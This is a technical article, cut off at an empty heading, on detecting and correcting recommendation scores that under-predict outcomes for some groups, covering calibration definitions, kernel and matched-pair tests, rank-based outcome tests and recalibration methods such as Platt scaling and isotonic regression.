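# Correcting recommendation scores that under-predict for some groups: recalibration, cutoffs and their trade-offs

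## What it means for a score to under-predict a group

A recommender system selects, from a large stock of items, the few that a user of an online service will see. The items may be posts, films, jobs or advertisements. On many services they are people, as when a professional network suggests members to connect with or a recruiting tool lists candidates for a vacancy. Most such lists are ranked by a score, which is a model's predicted probability that some outcome, such as a click, a reply or an accepted invitation, will follow if the item is shown. Sometimes the scores under-predict a group, meaning that they run too low for its members, who then appear further down the list than their real prospects warrant.

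### From a stock of candidates to a few slots

Platforms build a list in stages because running a large model over every item would take too long. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommenders, describes the usual stages: candidate generation uses fast methods to cut billions of items down to a small subset, ranking scores that subset with a larger model, and re-ranking adjusts the order for aims such as diversity or revenue.

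X, the social network formerly named Twitter, has published much of its code, so the details are unusually visible there. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the 2025 release and found that the "For You" feed starts from about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A model then predicts how the user will react to each. In the version that X (2026) documents, the model outputs a separate probability for each of fifteen actions, from liking the post to blocking its author. A weighted sum turns these into one number:

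final score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of action k and wₖ is the weight X gives that action. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. The system sorts the posts by final score and keeps the top ones.

The weights differ a great deal. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like in the 2023 code, and reports that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. LinkedIn, Meta and Pinterest also combine predictions in a weighted sum, according to *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity* (DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues, 2023). Any error in the predictions for a group is multiplied by these weights. Suppose the model puts the chance of a reply 0.01 too low for one group's posts. Under the 2023 weights, their final scores are 0.135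 too low, the same effect as putting the chance of a like 0.27 too low. With a reply weight of 5.0, the scores are 0.05 too low. Under-prediction can be defined with a single outcome, which makes the definitions easier to follow.

### Who bears the cost

Every recommendation of a person involves a viewer, who sees the list, and a recommended member, who may or may not appear on it. The same member takes both roles at different times. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) applies a different standard to each role. Viewers should get a decent quality of service whatever group they belong to. Recommended members compete for scarce slots, so equally qualified candidates should get similar scores regardless of group. (This differs from the criterion that statisticians call equal opportunity, which compares selection rates among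 candidates who would have the outcome.) Academic work makes the same distinction, using the terms user fairness and item fairness. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers usually equate the benefit to items with exposure, meaning how much the system shows an item to people.

The main harm of under-prediction is lost exposure. The viewer misses a somewhat better suggestion but still gets a full list, while a member who drops off that list gets no exposure from it. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, point out that attention concentrates at the top of a ranking, so small differences in score can produce large differences in visibility. When hundreds of candidates compete for ten slots, a member who scores 0.39 instead of 0.40 may not be seen at all.

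A wrong score doesn't always reduce exposure, though. If everyone on a list belongs to the under-predicted group and the error is the same for all of them, the order is still correct. DiCiccio and colleagues therefore propose measuring the harm as the average change in rank that a group's members would see if correct scores replaced the faulty ones.

Advertising at Meta provides some evidence that such errors change which candidates get through. *MARCO* (2026) compares one pooled model with a version that restores calibration separately for each kind of click intent. When the system cut its candidates to a number in the hundreds, the corrected version retained more of the available value, a lift of 0.38% over the pooled model. The gain is small, and the segments were kinds of click, not groups of people, but the mechanism is the same. When scores run low for one segment, the system eliminates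 candidates from that segment before the final stage.

### Calibration, group calibration and predictive parity

Write S for the score, G for the group, and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if it happens and Y = 0 if it does not. The expression P(Y = 1 | S = s) then stands for the share of candidates with the outcome among those whose score is s. A score has **calibration** if, for every value s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s.

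If scores are calibrated, 40% of the candidates with a score of 0.4 have the outcome. Calibration depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged but make the scores too low. *Lost in the Funnel* (Ragesh and Singh, 2026), a study of Microsoft's advertising system, also says that good ranking alone does not ensure reliable magnitudes.

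Calibration over the whole population can hide errors that cancel between groups. **Group calibration** rules this out. In the form that Benger and Ligett (2026) use in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, it requires, for every group g and every score s that occurs in it,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s.

**Under-prediction** for group g at score s is a failure of this equation in one direction:

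P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) > s.

**Predictive parity** compares the groups with each other instead of with the score. For any two groups a and b,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b).

Sufficiency, as textbooks call it, means that equal scores correspond to equal outcome rates across groups, whatever those rates are. Group calibration implies sufficiency, but not the reverse, which is why *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes equal calibration as the stronger notion.

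In a simple example, groups A and B have 1,000 candidates each, and the outcome is an accepted invitation to connect. In both groups, the model gives half the candidates a score of 0.4 and the other half 0.2.

| Group | Score | Candidates | Acceptances the score implies | True acceptances | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 500 | 200 | 200 | 0.4 |
| A | 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 100 | 0.2 |
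| B | 0.4 | 500 | 200 | 250 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 150 | 0.3 |

The scores are exactly right for A. For B they are 0.1 too low at both levels, so the group would produce 400 acceptances where its scores imply 300. B's true rate is 25% higher than the score at 0.4 and 50% higher at 0.2, so the error is proportionally larger at the lower score. The model under-predicts for B, and it also fails predictive parity because the same score corresponds to different acceptance rates in the two groups.

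An A candidate and a B candidate who both score 0.4 are tied for a slot, although the B candidate is the better prospect. With only two score levels, ties like this are the only harm. On a finer scale, the same gap of 0.1 would rank some B candidates below A candidates with a lower true chance. For example, a B candidate with a true chance of 0.45 would score 0.35 and rank below an A candidate at 0.4.

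Two obvious checks would miss or blur the problem. A reviewer who only counted how many people were selected from each group would find equal numbers at any cutoff, because the groups have identical scores. A reviewer who pooled the groups would find true rates of 0.45 and 0.25 and conclude that the model under-predicts by 0.05 for everyone, when the whole error falls on B.

If A's true rates in the table were also 0.5 and 0.3, both groups would be equally miscalibrated. Predictive parity would hold, because a score of 0.4 would correspond to a true rate of 0.5 in either group. Neither group would lose places to the other. The scores would still be too low, which matters wherever they enter a weighted sum or an auction bid, but the same correction for both groups (0.4 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.3) would fix them. In the original table, A and B need different corrections.

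Parity can hold even when scores rank two groups in the wrong order. DiCiccio and colleagues imagine a lender whose model always scores men's risk of default below one half and women's at one half or above. Because no man and woman share a score, parity holds trivially, even if women default less. DiCiccio and colleagues therefore also require that a higher score go with a higher outcome rate across groups as well as within them.

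The term "predictive parity" also has more than one meaning. Benger and Ligett apply it to yes-or-no decisions, where it means that outcome rates match across groups both among the selected and among the rejected, and they note that some authors require only the first. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses this narrower sense when it equates predictive parity in advertising with equal click-through rates among the people who see the ad. This amounts to equal precision above a cutoff. Precision depends on how far above the cutoff each group's candidates lie, so a score can satisfy the score-by-score condition without giving the groups equal precision.

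A low average score for a group does not prove under-prediction either. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues describe a recruiter whose search returns 80 men and 20 women. If women make up 20% of the people with the required skills, the scores may be accurate for both groups. One can still object to the result on other grounds, such as the barriers that kept women from acquiring the skills, but if the scores are accurate, the model is not rating women below their actual outcomes.

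"Calibrated recommendations" often refers to lists whose mix of items matches the user's past tastes, a sense Harald Steck introduced in 2018. For example, someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get roughly 70% romance and 30% action. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) surveys 53 papers on that idea. This sense concerns the make-up of a list and involves no outcome rates, so it has no bearing on under-prediction. A list can have the right mix of genres even when every score behind it is wrong.

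### How the gap arises

Consider an A candidate and a B candidate whose features, the inputs to the model, are identical: same job title, same number of connections, same recent activity. If those features do not reveal the group, the model has to give both the same score. The best it can do is the average rate among everyone with those features,

score = q × (A's rate) + (1 − q) × (B's rate),

where q is A's share of such candidates. With rates of 0.4 and 0.5 and nine A candidates for every B candidate, the score is 0.41. That is 0.01 too high for A and 0.09 too low for B. A missing feature creates the error, and the imbalance in numbers puts nearly all of it on the smaller group. As q approaches 1, the score approaches the 0.4 in the table.

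Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) prove in *Group calibration is a byproduct of unconstrained learning* that, under reasonable conditions, a model's departure from group calibration is bounded by how far its loss exceeds that of the best possible score. A well-trained model should therefore be close to calibrated for each group without special effort, provided its features carry enough information to identify the group. Without that information, even a model that makes the best use of its features can under-predict for a group.

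Too little data from B can have the same effect even when the features are adequate, because the model then relies on patterns that fit A. De Pasquale and colleagues list minority users, niche interests and historically under-exposed creators among the cases where models underestimate an item's value. They also describe a feedback loop that sustains the error, in which low scores lead to little exposure and little exposure yields little new data. But under-prediction can also occur without scarce data. LinkedIn's People Also Viewed, a panel of suggested profiles, under-predicted for women even though Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues found that 45% of its recommended members were women.

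A feature can also mean different things in different groups. In A, members with few connections might be uninterested, while in B they might be new and eager to build a network. A model that fits one relation to both groups will be wrong about at least one of them. A score that was accurate at launch can also become inaccurate through drift. If B's members start accepting more invitations after training ends, the model will keep predicting their old, lower acceptance rate.

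### Where a correction can enter

Engineers can change the data, the training or the output. Hsu and colleagues compare these options by how much work and how much information about group membership each requires. Changing the data, such as by gathering more examples from B or finding the missing feature, addresses the cause most directly, but it takes a close understanding of each feature and is hard to repeat across a company with many models. Changing the training means altering what the model optimises, such as by adding a penalty for errors that differ between groups. These methods may need group membership only during training, but a penalty that suits one type of model may not suit another.

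Post-processing changes a trained model's scores or decisions without changing the model itself. It is the easiest of the three approaches to try, because an engineer can fit the correction from scores and recorded outcomes, without access to the model's internals, and test the live system with and without it. However, most post-processing methods require each candidate's group at the time of prediction, and many organisations either do not hold that information or restrict access to it. Post-processing also cannot supply a missing feature. If two B candidates both score 0.4, a correction that uses only score and group will still give them the same score, however different their real chances are.

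## How to tell whether a score under-predicts a group

To look for under-prediction, an analyst needs past scores, the outcomes that followed, and each candidate's group. The analyst then plots each group's outcome rate against the score, estimates the underlying curves, tests whether they differ by more than chance, and calculates how much exposure the under-predicted group loses because of the difference.

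### Plotting outcomes against scores

A single candidate either accepts an invitation or does not, so the analyst has to estimate outcome rates by averaging over candidates with similar scores. The traditional method divides the score range into bins and, for each group, plots the outcome rate in each bin against the bin's average score. On this calibration plot, a calibrated group's points lie on the diagonal, and points above it indicate under-prediction. In the earlier example of invitations to connect, group A's points would lie on the diagonal and group B's would lie 0.1 above it.

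The choice of bins can change the gap that a plot shows between groups. In *A graphical method of cumulative differences between two subpopulations*, Tygert (2021) simulated two groups whose outcomes diverge in sudden jumps at high scores. Ten bins smoothed the jumps away, while fifty bins left too few cases at low scores to average out the noise. A wide bin can also show a gap between groups whose scores are both perfectly calibrated. For example, if group A's scores average 0.42 in a bin from 0.4 to 0.5 and group B's average 0.48, their outcome rates in that bin will differ by 0.06.

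Some formal tests also use bins. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) uses a chi-squared test to compare outcome frequencies for black and white people in each bin. It reports significant differences for three models but not for a fourth, which used gradient boosting. These tests are easy to run, but any distortion from the binning also affects their results.

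### How bins distort the calibration error

The usual summary of a calibration plot is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between score and outcome rate:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · |ȳₖ − s̄ₖ|

In this formula, nₖ is the number of cases in bin k, n is the total number of cases, ȳₖ is the bin's outcome rate and s̄ₖ is its average score. The ECE for B in the example is 0.1. It would also be 0.1 if every B score were 0.1 too high, because the absolute value discards the sign. A high ECE for one group is therefore a reason to look at the plot, but it is not evidence of under-prediction.

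The absolute value also prevents chance errors from cancelling. In a bin of 13 cases with a true rate of 0.5, the observed rate differs from the true rate by about 0.11 on average, and the whole difference counts as calibration error. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with 200 cases and 15 bins and consistently got a large ECE. A small group has fewer cases per bin, so its ECE tends to be higher than a large group's even when both are equally well calibrated.

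Binning can also make the ECE too low, because errors cancel if the scores are too low in one half of a bin and too high in the other. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of cases give less biased results than bins of equal width, and that the best number of bins grows with the sample. Their variant of the ECE keeps adding bins as long as the outcome rate rises from each bin to the next. When they used it to choose a recalibration method for each of ten image classifiers, they picked the best method for seven, compared with three when they used the ordinary ECE.

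### A kernel estimate in place of bins

DiCiccio and colleagues replace the bins with a moving weighted average, the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. To estimate group g's outcome rate at a score s, it uses all of the group's cases but gives more weight to those with scores near s:

f̂_g(s) = Σᵢ Yᵢ K((Sᵢ − s)/h) / Σᵢ K((Sᵢ − s)/h)

The function K, called the kernel, sets how fast the weight falls with distance, and the bandwidth h sets the scale of that distance. A common choice is K(x) = exp(−x²/2). With this kernel, h = 0.05 and s = 0.40, a case that scored 0.40 has weight 1, a case at 0.45 has weight 0.61 and a case at 0.50 has weight 0.14.

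The bandwidth has much the same role as the width of a bin, since a large h blurs the curve and a small h leaves it noisy. DiCiccio and colleagues prove that the estimate is approximately normal around the true rate in large samples, provided that h shrinks as the number of people M grows, but slowly enough that M·h still increases. This gives each curve a standard error (SE), and the analyst can then test the gap between groups at a chosen score:

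z = (f̂_B(s) − f̂_A(s)) / √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Testing more scores raises the chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction limits this chance by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With ten scores and an overall level of 5%, a gap is significant only if its p-value is below 0.5%.

Some statisticians would discard kernels along with bins. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, object that both force the analyst to choose between noise and detail. They cite *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022), which proves that error measures built this way need far denser data than cumulative ones to reach the same statistical power. The cumulative method sorts a group's cases by score and keeps a running total of outcome minus score:

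Cⱼ = (1/n) · [(Y₁ − S₁) + … + (Yⱼ − Sⱼ)], with C₀ = 0

The running total rises where the scores are too low, and its slope there is the size of the gap. The Kuiper metric summarizes the graph as the distance between the highest and lowest totals. It is about 0.1 for B's 1,000 candidates, whereas perfectly calibrated scores would give about 0.02 on average by chance. With 100 candidates, chance alone would give about 0.07, so the same gap would be hard to distinguish from noise.

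The cumulative method is a good first check because it needs no bandwidth. But correcting the scores requires the curve itself, which is hard to estimate without some kind of smoothing. Guy and colleagues also treat outcomes as independent when they calculate significance, but the outcomes in a recommender's records seldom are.

### When the same people appear many times

One member may appear in thousands of recommendations and another in two. A thousand records from one person contain much less information about a group than one record from each of a thousand people. DiCiccio and colleagues therefore weight each record by 1/n_m, where n_m is the number of records from person m, so that everyone counts equally:

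f̂_g(s) = [Σ_m (1/n_m) Σᵢ Y_{m,i} K((S_{m,i} − s)/h)] / [Σ_m (1/n_m) Σᵢ K((S_{m,i} − s)/h)]

The outer sums run over the people in group g and the inner sums over each person's records. The standard errors allow for any dependence among records from the same person.

A simulation by DiCiccio and colleagues illustrates how much this can matter. They generated 50,000 samples for each of two groups with the same distribution of scores, and gave group 2 slightly better outcomes than group 1 at equal scores, so the scores under-predicted for group 2 relative to group 1. They then added 1,000 samples from each of ten people to group 1, so that these people supplied a sixth of its records, and raised their expected outcomes by 0.7 times the score. The ordinary curves crossed over, and group 1 appeared to be the under-predicted group at most scores. When each person counted equally, the curves returned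 to their original order.

The case is deliberately extreme, but very active users are common enough online to make the risk real. In another simulation, scores were better calibrated for people with more records, and the user-weighted estimate of calibration error was far less biased than the 15-bin ECE or the variant from Roelofs and colleagues. When records were independent, all three did about equally well. The advantage therefore seems to come more from the weighting than from the kernel, and an analyst could apply the same weights to bins.

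Medical researchers have a similar problem with patients from the same hospital. Barreñada, Campo and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling*, tested a model of ovarian cancer risk in 14 clusters of patients, where the share of malignant tumours ranged from 16% to 72%. Their methods combine calibration curves from different centres and add an interval for where a new centre's curve would probably lie. They report that an ordinary pooled curve had a similar calibration error when samples were small, so ignoring the clusters does not always distort the average curve.

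Whether a score under-predicts can also depend on whether people or records are weighted equally. Among people with a given score, **per-user calibration** gives each person equal weight, while **per-event calibration** gives each record equal weight. The two agree when the number of records per person is unrelated to the outcome rate at that score. Suppose 100 members of a group all score 0.4 every time they appear. Ninety of them appear once each and have an acceptance rate of 0.5, while ten appear 27 times each and have a rate of 0.3. The average over people is 0.48, so the score under-predicts per user, but the average over all 360 records is 0.35, so it over-predicts per event.

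DiCiccio and colleagues recommend the per-user version, using health screening as an example. People with good access to care may repeat a test until it comes back positive, and the extra negative results lower the per-event rate of any group with many affluent members. Yet most people would take a score of 0.6 to mean that 60% of the people who receive it have the disease. The choice is less obvious for a recommender. The per-user version suits the question of how the system treats its members, but a platform that wants as many accepted invitations as possible has a per-event goal. The proof for the per-user version also assumes that different people's records are independent. When a system recommends people, each recommendation involves both a member and a viewer, so one viewer's habits affect the records of many members.

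### Groups whose scores never overlap

All these comparisons need candidates from both groups at similar scores. The lender described earlier has none, because its model scores all men below one half and all women at or above it, so predictive parity holds vacuously. If men who score 0.3 default 40% of the time and women who score 0.6 default 20% of the time, the model wrongly rates the women as riskier but still satisfies the basic definition of predictive parity.

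DiCiccio and colleagues rule this out with the ordering condition mentioned earlier. Write f_g(s) for the true outcome rate of group g at score s. For any two groups g and g′, and any scores s and s′ that occur in them,

if s < s′, then f_g(s) ≤ f_g′(s′).

The lender fails the condition because the lower score, 0.3, has an outcome rate of 40%, while the higher score, 0.6, has a rate of only 20%. The condition is still useful after a correction, since recalibrating each group separately can leave the groups with scores that no longer overlap. Full group calibration guarantees that the condition holds, because each score then equals its outcome rate.

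Estimated curves can hide the lack of overlap. The kernel above gives every case some weight at every score, so the formula produces an outcome rate for women at 0.45 even though no woman scored below 0.5. That rate comes almost entirely from the women who scored closest to 0.5. So an analyst should plot how many cases each group has along the score range and compare the curves only where both groups have enough cases.

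### How many places a group loses

A statistically significant gap may still cost a group very little. The measure of harm that DiCiccio and colleagues propose, the average change in rank after a correction, is

ΔRC_g = E[R(S) − R(S*) | G = g]

R is a candidate's position in the list, with 1 at the top. S* is the corrected score, which is the outcome rate for candidates with the same score and group. A positive value is the number of places the group's members lose on average. For example, a list of five might have correct scores for group A and scores that are 0.1 too low for group B.

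| Candidate | Score | Corrected score | Current rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 | 2 |
| A2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2 | 3 |
| B1 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 3 | 1 |
| A3 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 4 | 5 |
| B2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 5 | 4 |

One member of B loses two places and the other loses one, an average of 1.5, and each member of A gains one. An error in the scores changes people's ranks only when it is larger than the gap to a competitor from the other group. If A's three scores were 0.60, 0.55 and 0.20 instead, the correction would change no one's rank, although B's calibration plot would look the same.

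The plain average gives a fall from 1st to 3rd the same weight as a fall from 301st to 303rd. DiCiccio and colleagues suggest one remedy, which is to count only the top few slots. For systems that select by a cutoff, they define a similar measure, the change in each group's selection rate.

### Why ranked lists are harder to test

In a ranked list, a recorded response depends on where the candidate appeared as well as on the candidate, which the analysis so far has ignored. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) summarises research showing that clicks vary with an item's position, the items around it and users' trust that the system puts the best results first. Suppose B's members tend to appear in crowded lists, where a score of 0.4 puts them only tenth and half the viewers never scroll that far. If 50% of the viewers who see these members would invite them to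 connect, the log will show invitations from only 25% of all viewers. The score of 0.4 will then look too high, even though it is below the true rate of 50%.

Separating the effect of position from an item's quality requires the same item, or items with similar features, to appear in different positions. Hager and colleagues analyse a common model in which the log-odds of a click are θₖ + γ, where θₖ is the effect of position k and γ is the item's relevance. If an item appears only in position k, one can add any number to θₖ and subtract it from γ without changing the predicted clicks. The data then can't show whether the item is good but badly placed or bad but well placed. A ranker that always places B's members low does not provide the variation needed to tell.

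Differences between viewers can also distort the comparison. *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness* (Prost, Packer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two viewers and two groups of items, Orange and Blue. For both viewers, the relevant Orange items rank below the relevant Blue ones. Averaged over the viewers, however, Orange has the better mean position, 4.3 against 4.7, because most of the relevant Blue items are relevant to one viewer, a casual user for whom the system ranks all relevant items poorly.

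The same reversal can make a calibration plot misleading. In *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness*, Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues (2023) simulate a ranker that serves two kinds of query, U and V, where a query is one request for a list. If a sixth of type 1 items and three quarters of type 2 items appear in U queries, the outcome rates at a score of 0.4 are as follows.

| Items scored 0.4 | In U queries | In V queries | Overall |
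|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Type 2 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Scores for both types are perfectly calibrated overall. But in every list, type 1 items do better than type 2 items with the same score, so they should rank higher. In the simulation, raising type 1 scores improved the ranking but left them miscalibrated. For ranked lists, the fairest comparison is therefore between items shown together to the same viewer.

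### An outcome test that needs only ranks

Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, make that comparison without using scores. They build on a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed in 1957. If a decision-maker holds one group to a higher standard, members of that group who only just pass will do better than others who only just pass. In a ranked list, the equivalent comparison is between two adjacent entries.

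They call a ranker unbiased if it maximises the expected value of Σ w_r Y_r, where Y_r is the outcome of the candidate at rank r and the weights w_r fall from the top of the list to the bottom. Take all lists in which, say, an A member is at rank a and a B member is at a lower rank b. An unbiased ranker must satisfy

E[Y_a − Y_b] ≥ 0.

If the lower-ranked candidates did better on average, swapping the two whenever this pattern occurred would raise the total, so the ranker could not have been maximising it. Only neighbouring ranks need checking, because adding up their inequalities gives the inequalities for wider gaps.

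The test assumes that the auditor measures the outcome the ranker is meant to maximise. A platform that also ranks for variety might fail the test without having misjudged anyone. The basic version also assumes that rank does not affect the outcome. If an experiment with randomised order shows that the higher position multiplies responses by 1 + γ, the auditor tests E[Y_a − (1 + γ)Y_b] ≥ 0 instead. For example, a pair passes the basic test if the higher candidate has a response rate of 0.30 and the lower candidate has 0.28. But if the higher position raises responses by 10%, the lower candidate would have reached 0.308 there, so the order is wrong.

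The test detects only reversals, so it can miss under-prediction. Suppose the A member has a true chance of 0.60, and the B member ranked below has a true chance of 0.55 but a score of 0.45. The order is correct, so the test detects nothing. Roth and colleagues prove that an auditor who has only ranks, groups and outcomes cannot do better, since any data that satisfy the inequalities could have come from an unbiased ranker with suitable private information. The problem is smaller in long lists, because neighbours are closer in quality.

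The researchers tried the test on InstaJobs, a LinkedIn algorithm that notified members about job openings. For about 193,000 jobs, they ranked up to 11 notified candidates by score and compared neighbours. When a woman ranked directly above a man, the man had the better outcome on average. This held at all ten ranks, and eight of the ten differences were individually significant. There was no such reversal when a man ranked above a woman. Men also had better outcomes than women with the same score, even after an adjustment for differences within each tenth of the score range. The algorithm was therefore under-predicting for men relative to women. This is strong evidence for the basic test, but InstaJobs did not show anyone a ranked list, so position bias did not arise and the correction for it was not tested.

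### Matching candidates with nearly equal scores

Engineers inside a company usually have the scores, and Korevaar and colleagues, who worked at Meta, use them to build a more sensitive test. Within each query they pair an item i from group g with an item j from outside it whose score is equal or slightly higher, by at most a small threshold ε:

0 ≤ s(j) − s(i) ≤ ε

The matched pair calibration metric is the average difference in outcomes, y(i) − y(j), over all such pairs. If the ranker scores both groups correctly, the metric should be close to zero. A clearly positive value means that the scores are too low for g relative to its competitors. In the simulated ranker above, the outcomes of paired items scored 0.4 differ on average by 0.16 in U queries and by 0.08 in V queries, so the metric detects a gap that can't be seen in the overall calibration plot.

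A larger ε includes more pairs, but in some of them the difference in score is justified. Korevaar and colleagues recommend using the closest pairs, and only as many as the statistical analysis requires. An analyst can reduce position bias, though not remove it, by keeping only pairs in adjacent positions, but this widens the confidence intervals. One item can also belong to several pairs, so the standard errors have to account for the overlap.

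Korevaar and colleagues also prove that if the metric is positive at every small score gap, adding a small bonus to all of g's scores improves the expected value of the list. The proof assumes that the difference in outcomes between two items depends only on the difference in their scores, not on the viewer or the query. This is a strong assumption, and their own simulated ranker violates it, with its gaps of 0.16 and 0.08, although the bonus still helped.

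They then applied the metric to MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, with genres as the groups. For documentaries it was 0.278, meaning that viewers rated them higher than other films with almost the same score. Calibration by genre reduced the figure to 0.066, still clearly above zero, even though the researchers fitted and tested the calibration on the same data. Calibration increased the error for musicals and thrillers. It had little effect on the lists, however. A standard measure of ranking quality, on which a perfect order scores 1, went from 0.9590 to 0.9595, a difference within the margin of error.

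## Recalibrating each group's scores

The most direct repair for under-prediction is to replace each score with the outcome rate of past candidates who had the same score and belonged to the same group. A member of group g who scores s gets the corrected score

t(s, g) = E(Y | S = s, G = g),

where E stands for the average, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the share of candidates who have it. The function t is a **recalibration map**. Engineers fit one for each group on recorded outcomes, and the live system then applies it to new scores.

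In the earlier example of groups A and B, A's scores of 0.4 and 0.2 are already right, so A's map doesn't change them. B's map raises 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.3. The table shows what happens when the platform fills its slots from the top of the ranking and breaks ties at random.

| Slots | B members selected, before | B members selected, after | Expected acceptances, before | Expected acceptances, after |
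|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 500 | 225 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 450 | 450 |
| 1,500 | 750 | 1,000 | 575 | 600 |

Under the old scores, 1,000 candidates tie at 0.4. If the platform has 500 slots, half go to A members, who accept less often. After the correction, all 500 go to B members, who now score 0.5. With 1,000 slots, the platform selects the same people before and after the correction. With 1,500, the correction gives the last 500 slots to B members at 0.3 instead of an even mix of the two groups.

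B's members keep their order among themselves because the map is strictly increasing, so a higher old score always becomes a higher new one. Only the order between A and B changes, so the gain depends on where the platform cuts the list. With 500 slots, A drops abruptly from 250 places to none, although with a finer scale of scores the change would usually be more gradual.

DiCiccio and colleagues point out that predictive parity requires less than this. Engineers could leave A's scores alone and replace each B member's score with the score at which A's members have the same outcome rate. This adjustment is enough when the platform ranks by the score alone.

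### Four ways to fit the map

Nobody knows the true outcome rates, so engineers have to estimate them. Binning is the simplest method. It gives every member of the group the average outcome in their score bin:

t(s, g) = (positive outcomes in g's bin) / (cases in g's bin)

Binning replaces each score with the outcome rate in its bin, and assumes only that this rate changes little within the bin. With a single bin, everyone in the group gets the same score, which is calibrated but useless for ranking the group's members. With too many bins, some contain no positive outcomes and get a rate of zero. Binning also needs a lot of data because it estimates each bin's rate separately. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) shows that the number of cases binning needs to reduce the calibration error to ε grows as K/ε², where K is the number of bins. Fitting a curve with a few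 parameters needs only about 1/ε² if the curve has roughly the right shape.

Platt scaling fits such a curve. In the version that *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) uses, it first converts the score to log-odds, z = log(s/(1 − s)), and then fits two numbers, here one pair for each group:

t(s, g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_g z + b_g)))

For B, a = 0.86 and b = 0.35 give the right corrected scores, 0.5 and 0.3. Platt scaling suits small groups because it requires estimating only two numbers. Its weakness is that the curve has a fixed shape. If B's scores were also 0.1 too low at 0.8, the same curve would give 0.82 there instead of 0.9, and refitting it would spread the error over the whole range.

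Spotify's advertising system uses an even simpler version, temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a single number T. *An Audio-centric Multi-task Learning Framework for Streaming Ads Targeting on Spotify* (2025) reports that this method calibrated about as well as more complex ones and was much faster to train and deploy. But temperature scaling could not repair B's scores, because the value of T that raises 0.2 to 0.3 raises 0.4 only to 0.44.

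Isotonic regression drops the fixed shape and assumes only that the outcome rate never falls as the score rises. It chooses fitted values ŷ to

minimise Σᵢ (Yᵢ − ŷᵢ)², subject to ŷᵢ ≥ ŷⱼ whenever Sᵢ > Sⱼ.

Isotonic regression merges neighbouring scores when the higher score has the lower outcome rate. Suppose equal numbers of B members score 0.35 and 0.40, and their observed rates are 0.47 and 0.45. Both groups then get 0.46. The recalibrated scores form a step function whose steps depend on the data, and everyone on the same step is tied. If the true rate does fall over some range of scores, the method flattens the dip.

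Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, examined how much data Platt scaling and isotonic regression need. According to Liu's summary of their finding in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), isotonic regression matches or beats Platt scaling above roughly 1,000 cases, though the exact point depends on the model. If each group has its own recalibration map, this threshold applies to each group's cases separately.

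DiCiccio and colleagues prefer the kernel estimate f̂_g that they also use to test for under-prediction. They compute it at a grid of scores and draw straight lines between the points. For a score s between grid points l and u,

t(s, g) = f̂_g(l) + (s − l) · (f̂_g(u) − f̂_g(l)) / (u − l).

For example, if the estimates are 0.50 at a score of 0.40 and 0.56 at 0.45, a score of 0.42 becomes 0.524. This method assumes no particular shape for the curve, works for outcomes that are not yes-or-no, and can weight people equally, but it generally needs more data than the other methods. It also allows the curve to fall as scores rise, which reverses the order of some members of the same group. This reversal is right if their outcomes really do dip, but harmful if the dip is noise.

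DiCiccio and colleagues argue for kernels mainly on theoretical grounds. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared calibrators in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data, judging each method by how much it reduced the squared difference between predictions and outcomes. Smooth curves did better than binning. Platt scaling was among the three best methods for yes-or-no outcomes when applied to log-odds, but when applied to raw probabilities it made predictions worse on one of the three benchmarks for such outcomes. Isotonic regression improved when straight lines replaced its steps.

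Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, got less favourable results for Platt scaling with 21 types of model. Platt scaling reduced log-loss, a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, in only 49.8% of cases, while beta calibration, a related method with one more parameter, reduced it in 67.1%. Both studies fitted one map for everyone. Fitting a separate map for each group leaves less data for each map, which should strengthen the case for simple, smooth curves.

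### Calibrators from advertising

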